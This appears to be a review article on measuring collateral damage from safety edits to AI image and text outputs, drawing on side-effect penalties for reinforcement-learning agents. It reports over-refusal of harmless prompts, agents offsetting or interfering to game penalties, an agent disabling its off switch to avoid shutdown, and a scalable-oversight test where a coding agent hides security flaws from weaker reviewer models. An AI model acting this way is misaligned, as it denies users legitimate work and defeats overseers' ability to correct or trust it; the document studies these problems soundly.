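# Measuring collateral damage from safety edits to model outputs

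## Safety edits and the damage they can do

Companies that offer AI image and text generators often edit their outputs to remove harmful content, such as nudity, threats or insults. These edits can also destroy harmless content. Measuring this damage requires separate tests, because checking whether the harmful content is gone does not detect it.

In *REVISION*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) used LOCATEdit, an existing program that edits pictures from written descriptions, on a generated picture of a nude woman beside a clothed man. They instructed it to turn a naked woman with a man into a clothed woman with a man. The edit changed the man as well as the woman. LOCATEdit finds the area to edit by computing which parts of the picture correspond most strongly to the words "naked" and "clothed", then extends that area to parts with similar features. Another human figure has similar features,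 so the area grew to cover the man.

A safety edit is any change to a model, its prompt or its output that is made to remove harmful content. Collateral damage is the loss of harmless content, meaning, quality or ability that the edit causes. Singh and colleagues treat damage to harmless content that appears next to forbidden content as a security weakness. A user with ordinary access could request both together, let the safety system spoil the harmless part, and publish the result as evidence that the system fails. They report no case of this, but people who ask for scenes with several figures would run into the same fault without trying.

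### Four forms of edit

Most image systems in this literature are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes a little at each step, while the user's prompt steers the result. A developer can therefore intervene in the prompt, the model or the finished picture. Developers can also intervene in finished text in the same way.

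Changing the prompt is the least invasive option because it leaves the generator unchanged. A language model rewrites a risky prompt into a safer one before the generator receives it. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* that such a model rewrites prompts without seeing any images. Some rewritten prompts still lead to harmful images, and some prompts that would have produced a safe image are rewritten anyway, which dilutes what the user asked for. Other methods keep the wording but alter the numerical representation the generator converts it into.

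A developer can also change the model. Concept erasure alters an image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity or a particular celebrity. Researchers often test it on harmless stand-ins. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) uses objects such as couches and teddy bears, and finds that erasing them has unintended effects on neighbouring concepts. The edit applies to every later request, including the great majority that are harmless.

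A post-hoc edit, such as the repainting in the case of the nude woman and the clothed man, changes the finished image and leaves the generator untouched. A detector looks for harmful content in the picture, and a second program blurs, crops or repaints the area. *SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that can repeat this step over several rounds until it classes the picture as acceptable.

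The fourth form is rewriting a finished text. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, gave a language model the sentence "That was a dumb comment—think before you speak." When allowed to change the whole sentence, the model rewrote it as advice to consider one's words more carefully next time. This removed the insult but kept the correction, which is roughly what a good safety edit should do.

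Blocking is the extreme case of a safety edit. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes external defences that reject an unsafe prompt and return a black image, which discards the harmless parts of the request along with the harmful ones. Blocking is also common in deployed products. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers safety testing of its image generator, automated checks can refuse the request, stop the generation, or withhold the finished picture. A weaker answer falls between an edit and a block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that passes a biology question from Claude Fable 5, a language model, to a less capable model when a safety check flags it. The user gets a reply, but loses the abilities that only the stronger model has.

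### Residual harm and over-modification

An evaluator has to count two kinds of failure: residual harm, which is harmful content that remains after the edit, and over-modification, which is change beyond what was needed to remove the harm. Both terms come from Park, whose study compared rewriting only the marked harmful words with rewriting the whole sentence, and asked 31 people which they preferred.

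One of the inputs called someone a "waste of space", with an expletive. The narrow rewrite deleted only the expletive and left the personal attack, and 25 of the 31 people preferred the broader version. Another input read "You're a liar and a fraud. Everyone knows you're fake." The broader rewrite turned the accusation into an expression of concern and an offer to clear up a possible misunderstanding. The narrow one kept a softened accusation, and 23 people preferred it.

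Over-modification and collateral damage overlap but are not the same. A repaint that leaves a background wall a slightly different grey has changed more than it needed to but loses almost nothing. Some loss is unavoidable even when an edit changes only what it must. If a harmful object fills most of a picture, for example, no editor can recover what was behind it.

Residual harm and over-modification are each easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. A system that always returns a black square could score perfectly on a test of residual harm while being useless, and one that always returns the original image could score perfectly on a test of over-modification while being unsafe. Less extreme versions of this problem occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer can make an image generator safer simply by degrading its pictures.

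*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assembled harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft, along with harmful counterparts. It tested both sets on image generators that newer ones have since replaced. DALL-E 3, accessed through its API, and FLUX1.1-Pro responded safely to similar shares of the harmful prompts, 67.4% and 62.2%. But FLUX1.1-Pro refused 35.9% of the harmless prompts, almost twice DALL-E 3's 18.5%. In the category of illegal activities, FLUX1.1-Pro refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones (72.5% against 58.4%).

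Published safety reports differ in whether they cover both failures. OpenAI tested its image system on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models behind the product, 77.0% of the prompts across all categories of harm led to a safe picture, 21.9% to a block and 1.09% to a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. The tables include no harmless prompts, so they don't show how often the same checks block innocent requests. Anthropic's system card for the language model Claude Opus 5 reports harmless responses to harmful requests and refusals of benign requests separately. Park recommends reporting both failures separately for rewritten text, alongside any combined score.

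### What an edit can destroy

The most visible losses are in parts of a picture that the edit should have left alone, including the identities of people in it. When Singh and colleagues used LOCATEdit to replace the actor Brad Pitt with an unknown man, the change spread to the person next to him. A face altered this way can still look natural, so someone who sees only the edited picture may have no reason to suspect the change.

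An edit can lose the original meaning even when it changes only words. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless prompts so that image generators would stop refusing them, then judged by hand whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. They did for 66.2% of the prompts about sexual content but only 44.0% of those about illegal activities. A typical cause of failure was replacing a sensitive term with a vague euphemism. An edit can also change the speaker's stance. In Park's "dumb comment" example, the narrow rewrite kept almost every word of the original but turned criticism into praise by replacing "dumb" with "thoughtful".

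Safety edits can also reduce factual accuracy. The best evidence comes from a related practice, adding instructions to a prompt so that pictures show people of varied race and gender. These instructions aim to make pictures fairer rather than to remove harmful content, but they work in the same way as a safety edit of the prompt. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, had image generators depict participants in historical events and compared the results with records of who took part. For each picture they computed the share of racial groups that the generator had correctly shown or correctly left out. With DALL-E 3 this share averaged 64.9% without the added instruction and about 56.5% with it. The generator was often wrong even without the instruction, so only the drop of about eight points can be attributed to it.

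Safety edits can also reduce image quality. *PromptSafe* (2025) reports that UCE, a method that alters the generator, often overcorrects and leaves artifacts or blurred textures, and that images from another method, SafeGen, are often vague. The paper proposes a competing method, so independent measurements of these faults would be useful.

The last kind of loss occurs on requests that needed no edit. A model edited to stop producing one concept may do worse on unrelated requests, and a filter aimed at dangerous questions may block ordinary ones. An evaluator who examines only the outputs that needed an edit will miss this damage.

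### Some basic measurement terms

Many scores for images and text rest on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model, the encoder, computes from a text or a picture. Training places items with similar content close together, so the lists work like positions on a map with hundreds of dimensions. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

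The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, so only their direction counts. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25 = 0.96. CLIP is an encoder that handles both pictures and text. The CLIP score, as Jeon and colleagues define it, is the cosine similarity between the embedding of a prompt and that of a picture. Researchers often multiply it by 100.

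Cosine similarity can also measure damage directly. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) removed the directions associated with unsafe words from the embeddings of many terms, then compared each edited embedding with the original. Unsafe terms changed most, as intended, but harmless terms from related subjects, such as medical emergencies and combat sports, changed more than other harmless terms. High similarity doesn't prove that the meaning survived. "Dumb comment" and "thoughtful comment" can have similar embeddings despite their different meanings, because they share a word and most of their context.

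A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here usually harmful and harmless. A false positive is a harmless item that it flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless items that the classifier flags. False positives matter for collateral damage because they trigger edits to harmless outputs, where every change is over-modification.

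The false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless items the evaluator chooses. A classifier that Park and colleagues trained on embeddings caught 94.5% of unsafe terms. It flagged 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms, but 27.0% of harmless terms from subjects close to the unsafe ones. Even at the lower rate, a filter can stop more harmless requests than harmful ones. If a filter with the same rates received 10,000 requests, of which 100 were harmful and the rest ordinary, it would stop about 95 harmful requests and about 337 harmless ones. A developer may knowingly accept false positives. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. A later update cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. That figure counts all diverted questions, including harmful ones,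 so it is not a false positive rate.

Rank correlation is the usual check on whether an automatic score agrees with people. The evaluator orders a set of edited outputs by the score, orders them again by human ratings, and compares the two orders. Using ranks avoids the problem that the score may run from 0 to 1 and the ratings from one to five. The most common version is Spearman's coefficient, which for n items without ties is

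ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. If people rank five pictures 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the score ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. A high value shows agreement about order only. It does not show how large a change in the score people would notice, or at what point they would call a picture damaged.

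The same coefficient can relate any two measurements. Cheng and colleagues found a value of 0.898 between safety on harmful prompts and refusal of harmless ones, meaning that safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts. This calculation used no human ratings of quality. Individual systems can still differ considerably despite the strong overall trend, as DALL-E 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro do.

An evaluator first chooses a baseline, the output or state to compare with the edited one, then scores what changed in the image or text and whether the intended content survived. If the edit altered the model, the evaluator also needs to test the model on unrelated requests. The evaluator then checks the automatic scores against human judgments, and finally weighs the damage against the harm that the edit removed.

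## Choosing a baseline, with lessons from side-effect measures for AI agents

To measure damage, an evaluator has to compare the edited output with a baseline. The unedited output is an imperfect baseline because it contains the harm that the edit should remove, so even a perfect edit will differ from it. Researchers analysed a similar problem earlier and in more detail for AI agents, which are programs that act to achieve a goal. They wanted to penalise agents for disturbing their surroundings but not for doing their job.

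### Breaking vases and breaking eggs

The agents in this research learn by reinforcement learning: they try actions, receive a numerical reward, and learn to choose the actions that bring more of it. A designer can usually describe the task in the reward but cannot list everything the agent should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give two examples of this difficulty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In one, an agent has to reach a destination quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking an egg are both irreversible, but going around the vase takes only a little longer, while an omelette requires broken eggs. A good rule would keep the agent from breaking the vase but still let it make the omelette.

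A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, however large the reward for making it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

total reward = r(s, a) − β · d(next state; baseline state)

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, where a state is a full description of the agent's surroundings at one moment. The deviation measure d turns the difference from the baseline state, the one used for comparison, into a number, and β sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is the same for eggs and vases, so only the size of the task reward makes the agent treat them differently. Suppose that breaking either object carries a penalty of 5 points. If the short path past the vase earns 1 extra point, the agent goes around. If the omelette earns 50, it breaks the eggs.

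Researchers call this kind of penalty an impact measure. Krakovna and colleagues split it into the baseline and the deviation measure, which a designer can choose separately. They tested combinations of the two in gridworlds, small simulated grids where an agent moves one square at a time, and found that each part can cause its own kind of bad behaviour.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works if nothing else in the world changes. In the Sushi gridworld, however, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who will eat it. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Eaten sushi is a departure from the starting state, so an agent with this baseline can reduce its penalty by knocking the dish off before the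 person can eat. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But this baseline causes a different problem, called offsetting, in the Vase gridworld. A vase travels along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent incurs a penalty at every step after the rescue. The agent therefore does best by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back so that it breaks after all.

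*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. At each step, it compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step alone. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the next baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent is penalized for the change only once.

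On its own, this comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. The usual remedy is to simulate both worlds forward, with the agent doing nothing in either, and compare them again later. The vase then breaks in one simulation and survives in the other, so the agent receives the penalty when it puts the vase down.

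Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline makes a different assumption about how the world comes to be in good order. The starting-state baseline assumes that it was already in order when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes that other processes will put it in order if the agent does nothing, and the stepwise version assumes that those processes, including people, keep adjusting to the agent's actions.

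### Measuring the distance from the baseline

A natural deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. The discount γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With γ = 1, distance stops mattering and R is the probability of ever getting there. The unreachability penalty is then

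d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

where s is the current state and s′ the baseline. Its weakness is that any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. After one irreversible act, the agent has nothing left to lose.

The Box gridworld tests for this. A box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. Pushing it right is also strictly irreversible, because the agent can push the box back but ends up on the other side of it. Unreachability gives both moves a penalty of 1, so the agent takes the shorter path and traps the box.

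Relative reachability takes account of every state the agent could have reached, instead of the baseline state alone:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. Each term is the loss in reachability of one state, with gains counted as zero. In a world of ten states, all reachable from the baseline, pushing the box right might cut off one state and pushing it into the corner might cut off six. The penalties would then be 0.1 and 0.6.

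Attainable utility replaces states with goals:

d(s; s′) = (1/|G|) Σ |V(s′) − V(s)|

The sum runs over a set G of auxiliary goals, which have nothing to do with the agent's task. For each goal, V(s) is the most reward the agent could still collect from state s by pursuing that goal. Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so even with arbitrary goals, the penalty usually includes damage that nobody thought to list. Five random goals were enough in their tests. Their method, attainable utility preservation, divides the summed change by the total value the agent could attain by doing nothing, so the penalty doesn't depend on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

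Relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility counts gains as well. Turner and colleagues use the example of an off switch to explain why gains should count. An agent that would otherwise be shut down can achieve more by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, counting gains also discourages the agent from making improvements. A designer can use either measure to penalize only losses or all changes.

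### Which combinations passed

Krakovna and colleagues ran each combination 20 times. For each one they tried eight values of β and kept the best, so the results show every penalty under favourable conditions.

| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (interference) | Only unreachability passes | All pass | All pass |
| Vase (offsetting) | All pass | Depends on the version | All pass |
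| Box (magnitude) | Unreachability fails, others pass | Unreachability fails, others pass | Unreachability fails, others pass |
| Off switch | All pass | Unreachability passes, others pass only if they count all changes | Not tested |

Unreachability passed the Sushi test with the starting-state baseline because its penalty had no influence on the agent's behaviour. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the agent can never return to the starting state and the penalty stays at its maximum.

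In the Vase world with the inaction baseline, unreachability and relative reachability passed if they counted only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so they didn't penalize it and the agent had nothing to offset. Versions that also counted gains failed. This is a problem for the inaction baseline because relative reachability and attainable utility had to count gains to pass the off-switch test, so no version of either measure passed both tests.

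Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, which involved a crate that can get stuck, a person in the agent's way, an off switch, a vase to rescue, and a moving pallet that the agent should not stop. The full method, with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on all changes, passed all five tests. They then changed one component at a time. The method failed the pallet and off-switch tests with the starting-state baseline, the vase test with the inaction baseline, and the off-switch test with a penalty on losses alone. Relative reachability, run with the inaction baseline and a penalty on losses, failed the vase and off-switch tests. They expected it to pass all five with their own method's baseline and counting rule.

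The two papers report different results on the off switch test. Every starting-state penalty passed in Krakovna and colleagues' version, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled the switch unless they raised the penalty's weight above 1. They normally held the weight at 0.67, whereas Krakovna and colleagues picked the best weight for each test, which may explain the difference. The papers also report different results for relative reachability on the vase test, because Turner and colleagues used a discounted version. They acknowledge that the undiscounted one passes.

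### Objections to impact measures

The stepwise baseline did best in these tests, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) soon described a case where it fails. An agent leaves a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, wind will knock over a vase inside. A stepwise penalty with forward simulation penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. In a baseline that runs from the beginning of the task, the vase is still intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

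Closing the door is a form of offsetting that the designer wants. Offsetting is bad when it undoes the point of the task, as with the rescued vase, and good when it undoes only a by-product. The 2020 paper recommends the baseline that runs from the beginning, and suggests that the task reward should cover every state in which the job remains done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, doubt that this is enough. A large reward for finished states could outweigh their side effects, many tasks have no finished state, and an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to resist shutdown. They conclude that the field still needs a baseline that separates good offsetting from bad.

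They also object that doing nothing is not always safe, since an agent that stops steering on a motorway will crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already answered part of this objection in 2020, arguing that the baseline represents what happens by default and need not be a good outcome. Its purpose is to exclude events the agent did not cause. But a bad default can also hide damage the agent does cause. The 2018 paper gives the example of a car on a winding road. If doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, the agent gets no stepwise penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

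Another objection is that the size of an effect may not match its importance. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces more, but harmless, waste. Increasing or decreasing the penalty doesn't help, because it depends on the mass of the waste rather than its toxicity. A penalty on all change would also discourage an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. Attainable utility can reflect such differences if the designer chooses suitable goals, but then the designer is again trying to specify everything that matters.

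Some environments are so sensitive that any action leads to a very different future. Every action then receives a large penalty, so the agent does nothing unless the penalty is made too weak to prevent harm. Even in less sensitive environments, the range of useful penalty weights may be narrow. A designer who starts with a heavy penalty and reduces it in steps could go from an agent that does nothing to an unsafe one in a single step.

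### Four baselines for an edited output

Papers about editing outputs seldom draw on research into side-effect measures for AI agents. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* shares that research's vocabulary, but the comparison is an analogy, not an established method. The safety edit corresponds to the agent's action, and the evaluator has to decide what the output should have looked like without damage.

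The original output is the baseline closest to inaction. Its drawback is that the measure counts the removal of the insult or the nude figure as damage, so every successful edit scores worse than no edit. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, describe a standard test for rewritten toxic text that has this drawback. It measures content preservation as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the toxic original and the rewrite. They note that comparing only these two texts works poorly when the text needs a lot of rewording, as toxic text often does.

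An evaluator can avoid counting the change needed to remove harm as damage by leaving the harmful part out of the comparison. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for a person's face, scoring visual change only outside the area the edit should alter. Alternatively, the evaluator can score harm removal separately and let it outweigh the unavoidable change, just as an agent's reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs.

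If the edit changed the model or the prompt, there may be no original output to compare with. The evaluator can create one by running the generator with and without the edit from the same seed, the number that sets a diffusion model's random starting noise. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) does this with Stable Diffusion 1.4. It gives the edited and unedited versions the same everyday captions and seeds, then compares each pair of pictures with LPIPS, a score of visual difference on which lower means more alike. Because the prompts are harmless, nothing in the pictures needed to change, so the evaluator doesn't have to separate necessary changes from collateral damage.

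The problem returns when the prompts include the forbidden concept, because a large difference is then partly intended. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) therefore reports the distance from the unedited model separately for erased concepts, for concepts the model should keep, and for 1,000 everyday captions. Averaging all three would mix intended change with damage.

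In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues arrived at the same idea for agents. They imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and should not break the vase in the others. This requires comparing against the particular world the agent is in, rather than an average over possible worlds. They describe this as fixing the random seed and could not see how to do it outside a simulation, but a developer who controls an image generator can do it easily.

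A shared seed also protects against the error in the Sushi world. Suppose a company installs a new safety edit and a general model update in the same week, then compares the new pictures with ones it saved a month ago. It would blame the edit for changes the update caused. The company can avoid this by running the updated model with and without the edit, from the same seed.

Matching seeds works badly if a small change to the model produces a different but equally good picture. A user who asked for a dog and got a different dog is no worse off, yet the LPIPS distance may be large. Agent researchers face the same problem in sensitive environments, where Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single histories. Image researchers can do something similar with FID and KID, which compare the overall statistics of two collections of pictures. *To Erase,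 or Not to Erase* reports both KID against a collection from the unedited model and LPIPS on matched pairs. FID and KID don't penalise an edit for replacing one dog with another, but they can't show which pictures got worse.

A safe version written by a person already includes the losses that removing the harmful content makes unavoidable. It keeps what its writer considered worth keeping, so a good edit should resemble it. Producing one takes a lot of work. For one Russian dataset that Protasov and colleagues used, one group of people rewrote the toxic sentences, another checked that the meaning was the same, and a third checked that the toxicity was gone. The human version is also only one of many good answers. A common measure of overlap with the reference, which counts shared sequences of characters, had almost no correlation with human ratings of fluency in five of their nine languages.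 Protasov and colleagues think this is because the measure penalizes rewrites that say the same thing in different words.

Their solution for content is to use both baselines:

score = w₁ · cos(original, rewrite) + w₂ · cos(rewrite, human version)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The combination reduces the bias towards leaving the text alone but may not remove it. If the toxic original has a similarity of 0.7 to the human version and the weights are equal, an editor that changes nothing scores (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85. A careful rewrite with a similarity of 0.75 to the original and 0.9 to the human version scores only 0.825. The evaluator still needs a separate test of whether the harm is gone. Protasov and colleagues include such a test, which also uses both baselines. A rewrite gets no credit if it is more toxic than the original, and full credit if a classifier rates it at least as neutral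 as the human version.

The last candidate is an unrelated reference, such as a collection of ordinary photographs. A score against it measures how much a picture looks like photographs in general. It can detect blurring or artifacts, but it is a poor measure of whether a particular edit preserved a particular picture. An editor could replace every person in the scene with an equally realistic stranger without worsening the score. Papers do not always make the reference clear. Zhang and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.5074 for unedited pictures, so their reference cannot have been the original images, which would have given 0.

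Because of these differences, the best baseline depends on the type of edit. For repainting a finished picture, the original output works well, with the harmful part left out. For a change to the model, matched seeds on harmless prompts work well, preferably along with a collection score. For rewritten text, where the harm may run through the whole sentence, a human-written version is worth the effort.

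When an editor works in several rounds, each round can be compared with the previous one or with the original output. The open door example supports comparing with the original. If the first round removes a harmless object and the second restores it, a round-by-round measure counts two changes, although the user has lost nothing. Small losses can also add up over many rounds even if each round looks acceptable compared with the one before.

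### Deciding what counts as damage

The fault that trapped the box in the corner also occurs in tests of outputs. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which builds a dataset of rewritten hate speech, labels a rewrite as having the same meaning if its cosine similarity to the original is above 0.70. This threshold is a reasonable way to discard bad examples, but as a measure of damage it has the same weakness as unreachability, because a rewrite at 0.69 and one at 0.10 fail equally. A developer comparing two failing editors could not use it to tell which is less destructive.

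The choice between counting losses and counting all changes matters for outputs too. A loss-only score misses invented content, such as an apology that a rewrite adds to a complaint, but a score that counts every change also penalises an edit that corrects a spelling mistake. *AraDetox* (2026), a dataset of rewritten Arabic posts, avoids the choice by using separate ratings. For 300 posts, raters judged whether the offence was gone, whether the main meaning and intention survived, and whether the rewrite introduced new information. An evaluator can then decide how serious each loss or addition is.

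These questions resemble the auxiliary goals in attainable utility, except that they check whether the output still has particular properties rather than whether the agent could still do particular things. For a picture, the questions might be whether the man is still there, whether his face is the same, and whether the sign behind him is legible. Enough yes-or-no answers together produce a graded score, just as undiscounted relative reachability in a predictable world averages many yes-or-no facts about which states remain reachable.

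Random questions probably wouldn't work as well as random goals. Turner and colleagues' five goals were enough because one accident in a small world affects many goals at once. The parts of a picture are less closely connected, and an edit can ruin a face without affecting anything else, so an evaluator has to choose questions about what users care about. As in the chemical plant example, measuring quantity alone can mislead, since a face may occupy 2% of a picture and matter more than the rest. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from people. An evaluator could weight questions in the same way.

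### Setting the weight by the violation rate

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, extend attainable utility in a way that brings it closer to the evaluation of outputs. They replace the auxiliary goals with arbitrary scorers, which may be small language models, safety checks or anything else that returns a number. The penalty for an action is

Δ = Σ |q(action) − q(baseline action)|

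where each q is one scorer and the baseline action is a cautious default. The system chooses the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is its usefulness according to the main agent and λ plays the part of β.

They also adjust λ automatically, which addresses the objection that nobody knows how to set it. After each decision, the system updates it by

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

where ℓ is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't, α is the violation rate that the designer will accept, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe actions to cancel one violation, so λ is stable when one action in 20 is a violation, which is the 5% target.

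The test used 300 real software problems. A coding agent wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten reviewers, all instances of a weaker model, scored the solutions. With targets of 5%, 10% and 20%, the system chose a flawed solution in 5.0%, 9.7% and 17.0% of cases, compared with 55.0% when it ignored the reviewers. The result depended little on the baseline. With a target of 10%, four ways of choosing the baseline action gave rates between 9.8% and 11.1%.

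The developer of an image editor could adjust the strength of its edits in the same way to meet a target for residual harm. This would require someone to check which outputs were still harmful, and a default that never causes a violation, such as a blocked image. The method would control the rate of violations but not collateral damage, which the developer would have to measure separately. In the software test, the chosen solutions fixed 29.0% of the problems without any restriction and 14.3% at the 5% target.

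### Where the analogy fails

Reachability describes which states an agent, such as one in a gridworld, can still move to. A finished picture or sentence has no states to move between, so the formulas for unreachability and relative reachability cannot be applied to it directly. We can reuse only their structure, which means choosing the baseline and the distance separately, using a graded measure, and deciding whether to count gains as well as losses.

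An impact measure also has a different purpose from an evaluation score. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that side-effects researchers use the baseline to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not to judge performance. An agent learns interference and offsetting because the penalty is part of its reward. An editor scored only after it has finished cannot learn to exploit the score. For outputs, a bad baseline misleads the evaluator before it makes the system behave badly.

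The agent researchers did not use their penalties as evaluation scores either. In both the 2018 paper and Turner and colleagues' study, a separate performance measure, hidden from the agent, recorded whether it had trapped the box or broken the vase. A deviation measure for outputs also needs an independent check, most obviously human judgment. The check matters more once developers use the score to train an editor or choose between editors, because the score then creates incentives, as the penalties did for agents. An editor trained to stay close to the original output, with no separate reward for removing harm, will learn to leave the harm in place.

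## Measuring visible change in the parts of an image that should stay the same

The evaluator marks the harmful region that should change, blacks it out in both the original and the repainted picture, and scores the difference in the rest. The evaluator also runs the editor on pictures that need no change, to measure how much of that difference the editor causes regardless of the task.

### Marking the edit region

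The evaluator should mark the region to be edited before running the editor, because someone who marks it afterwards may include areas the editor damaged. The editor's own mask has the same fault. When LOCATEdit clothed the nude woman and altered the man beside her, its mask covered them both, so a score that ignored the masked area would have shown no damage to the man. To compare two editors, Singh and colleagues take a box from a separate detector before any editing and use it for both.

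The size of the region matters too. Removing an object usually means removing its shadow, and if the region covers only the object, the missing shadow counts as damage. *ConserveEdit* (2026), which tests editing over several rounds, therefore includes both the target and its shadow in the region, with a three-pixel margin. A region that is too large hides damage. A rectangle around a standing person also contains some wall, furniture and perhaps a neighbour's arm, and an editor can ruin all of these without affecting the score. An outline of the person avoids most of this problem but takes longer to draw.

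Trained people can mark regions consistently. For *VDE Bench*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 students annotate edited document pages and accepted a page only if the average overlap between the annotators' boxes was above 0.95. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

Some edits leave no background to score. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Evaluation Is Enough*, compared image editors on PIE-Bench, a set of 700 editing tasks, of which only 556 had a usable background. A safety edit that redraws an entire picture also leaves no background, so the evaluator has to check whether the content was preserved instead of comparing pixels.

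### Pixel error

The simplest score is the mean squared error. A colour picture stores three numbers for each pixel, the amounts of red, green and blue, here on a scale from 0 to 1. If S is the original, T the edited picture and N the number of values compared, then

MSE = (1/N) Σ (S − T)²

The peak signal-to-noise ratio puts the same information on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE)

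A higher PSNR is better, and each 10 dB increase means a tenfold reduction in MSE. The 1 in the formula is the square of the largest possible value, so on a scale from 0 to 255 it becomes 255². Identical pictures have an MSE of 0 and an infinite PSNR.

Suppose that an edit changes 10% of a picture with a squared error of 0.04, which is a difference of 0.2 in each value. The remaining 90% changes by only 0.01, a squared error of 0.0001. The MSE of the whole picture is

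0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00409

and the PSNR is about 23.9 dB. Outside the edit region the MSE is 0.0001 and the PSNR is 40 dB. Nearly all the error in the whole-picture score comes from the change that the evaluator wanted, so that score says almost nothing about the background.

The way software applies the mask can distort the result. Jiang and colleagues set the edit region to zero in both pictures but still divide the total error by the number of values in the whole picture, which makes the average error too small. In the example above, this raises the background PSNR from 40 to about 40.5 dB. If the region covered half the picture, the increase would be 3 dB. This makes large edits look cleaner than small ones and makes scores from different papers hard to compare, but it doesn't affect a comparison between editors on the same pictures with the same masks.

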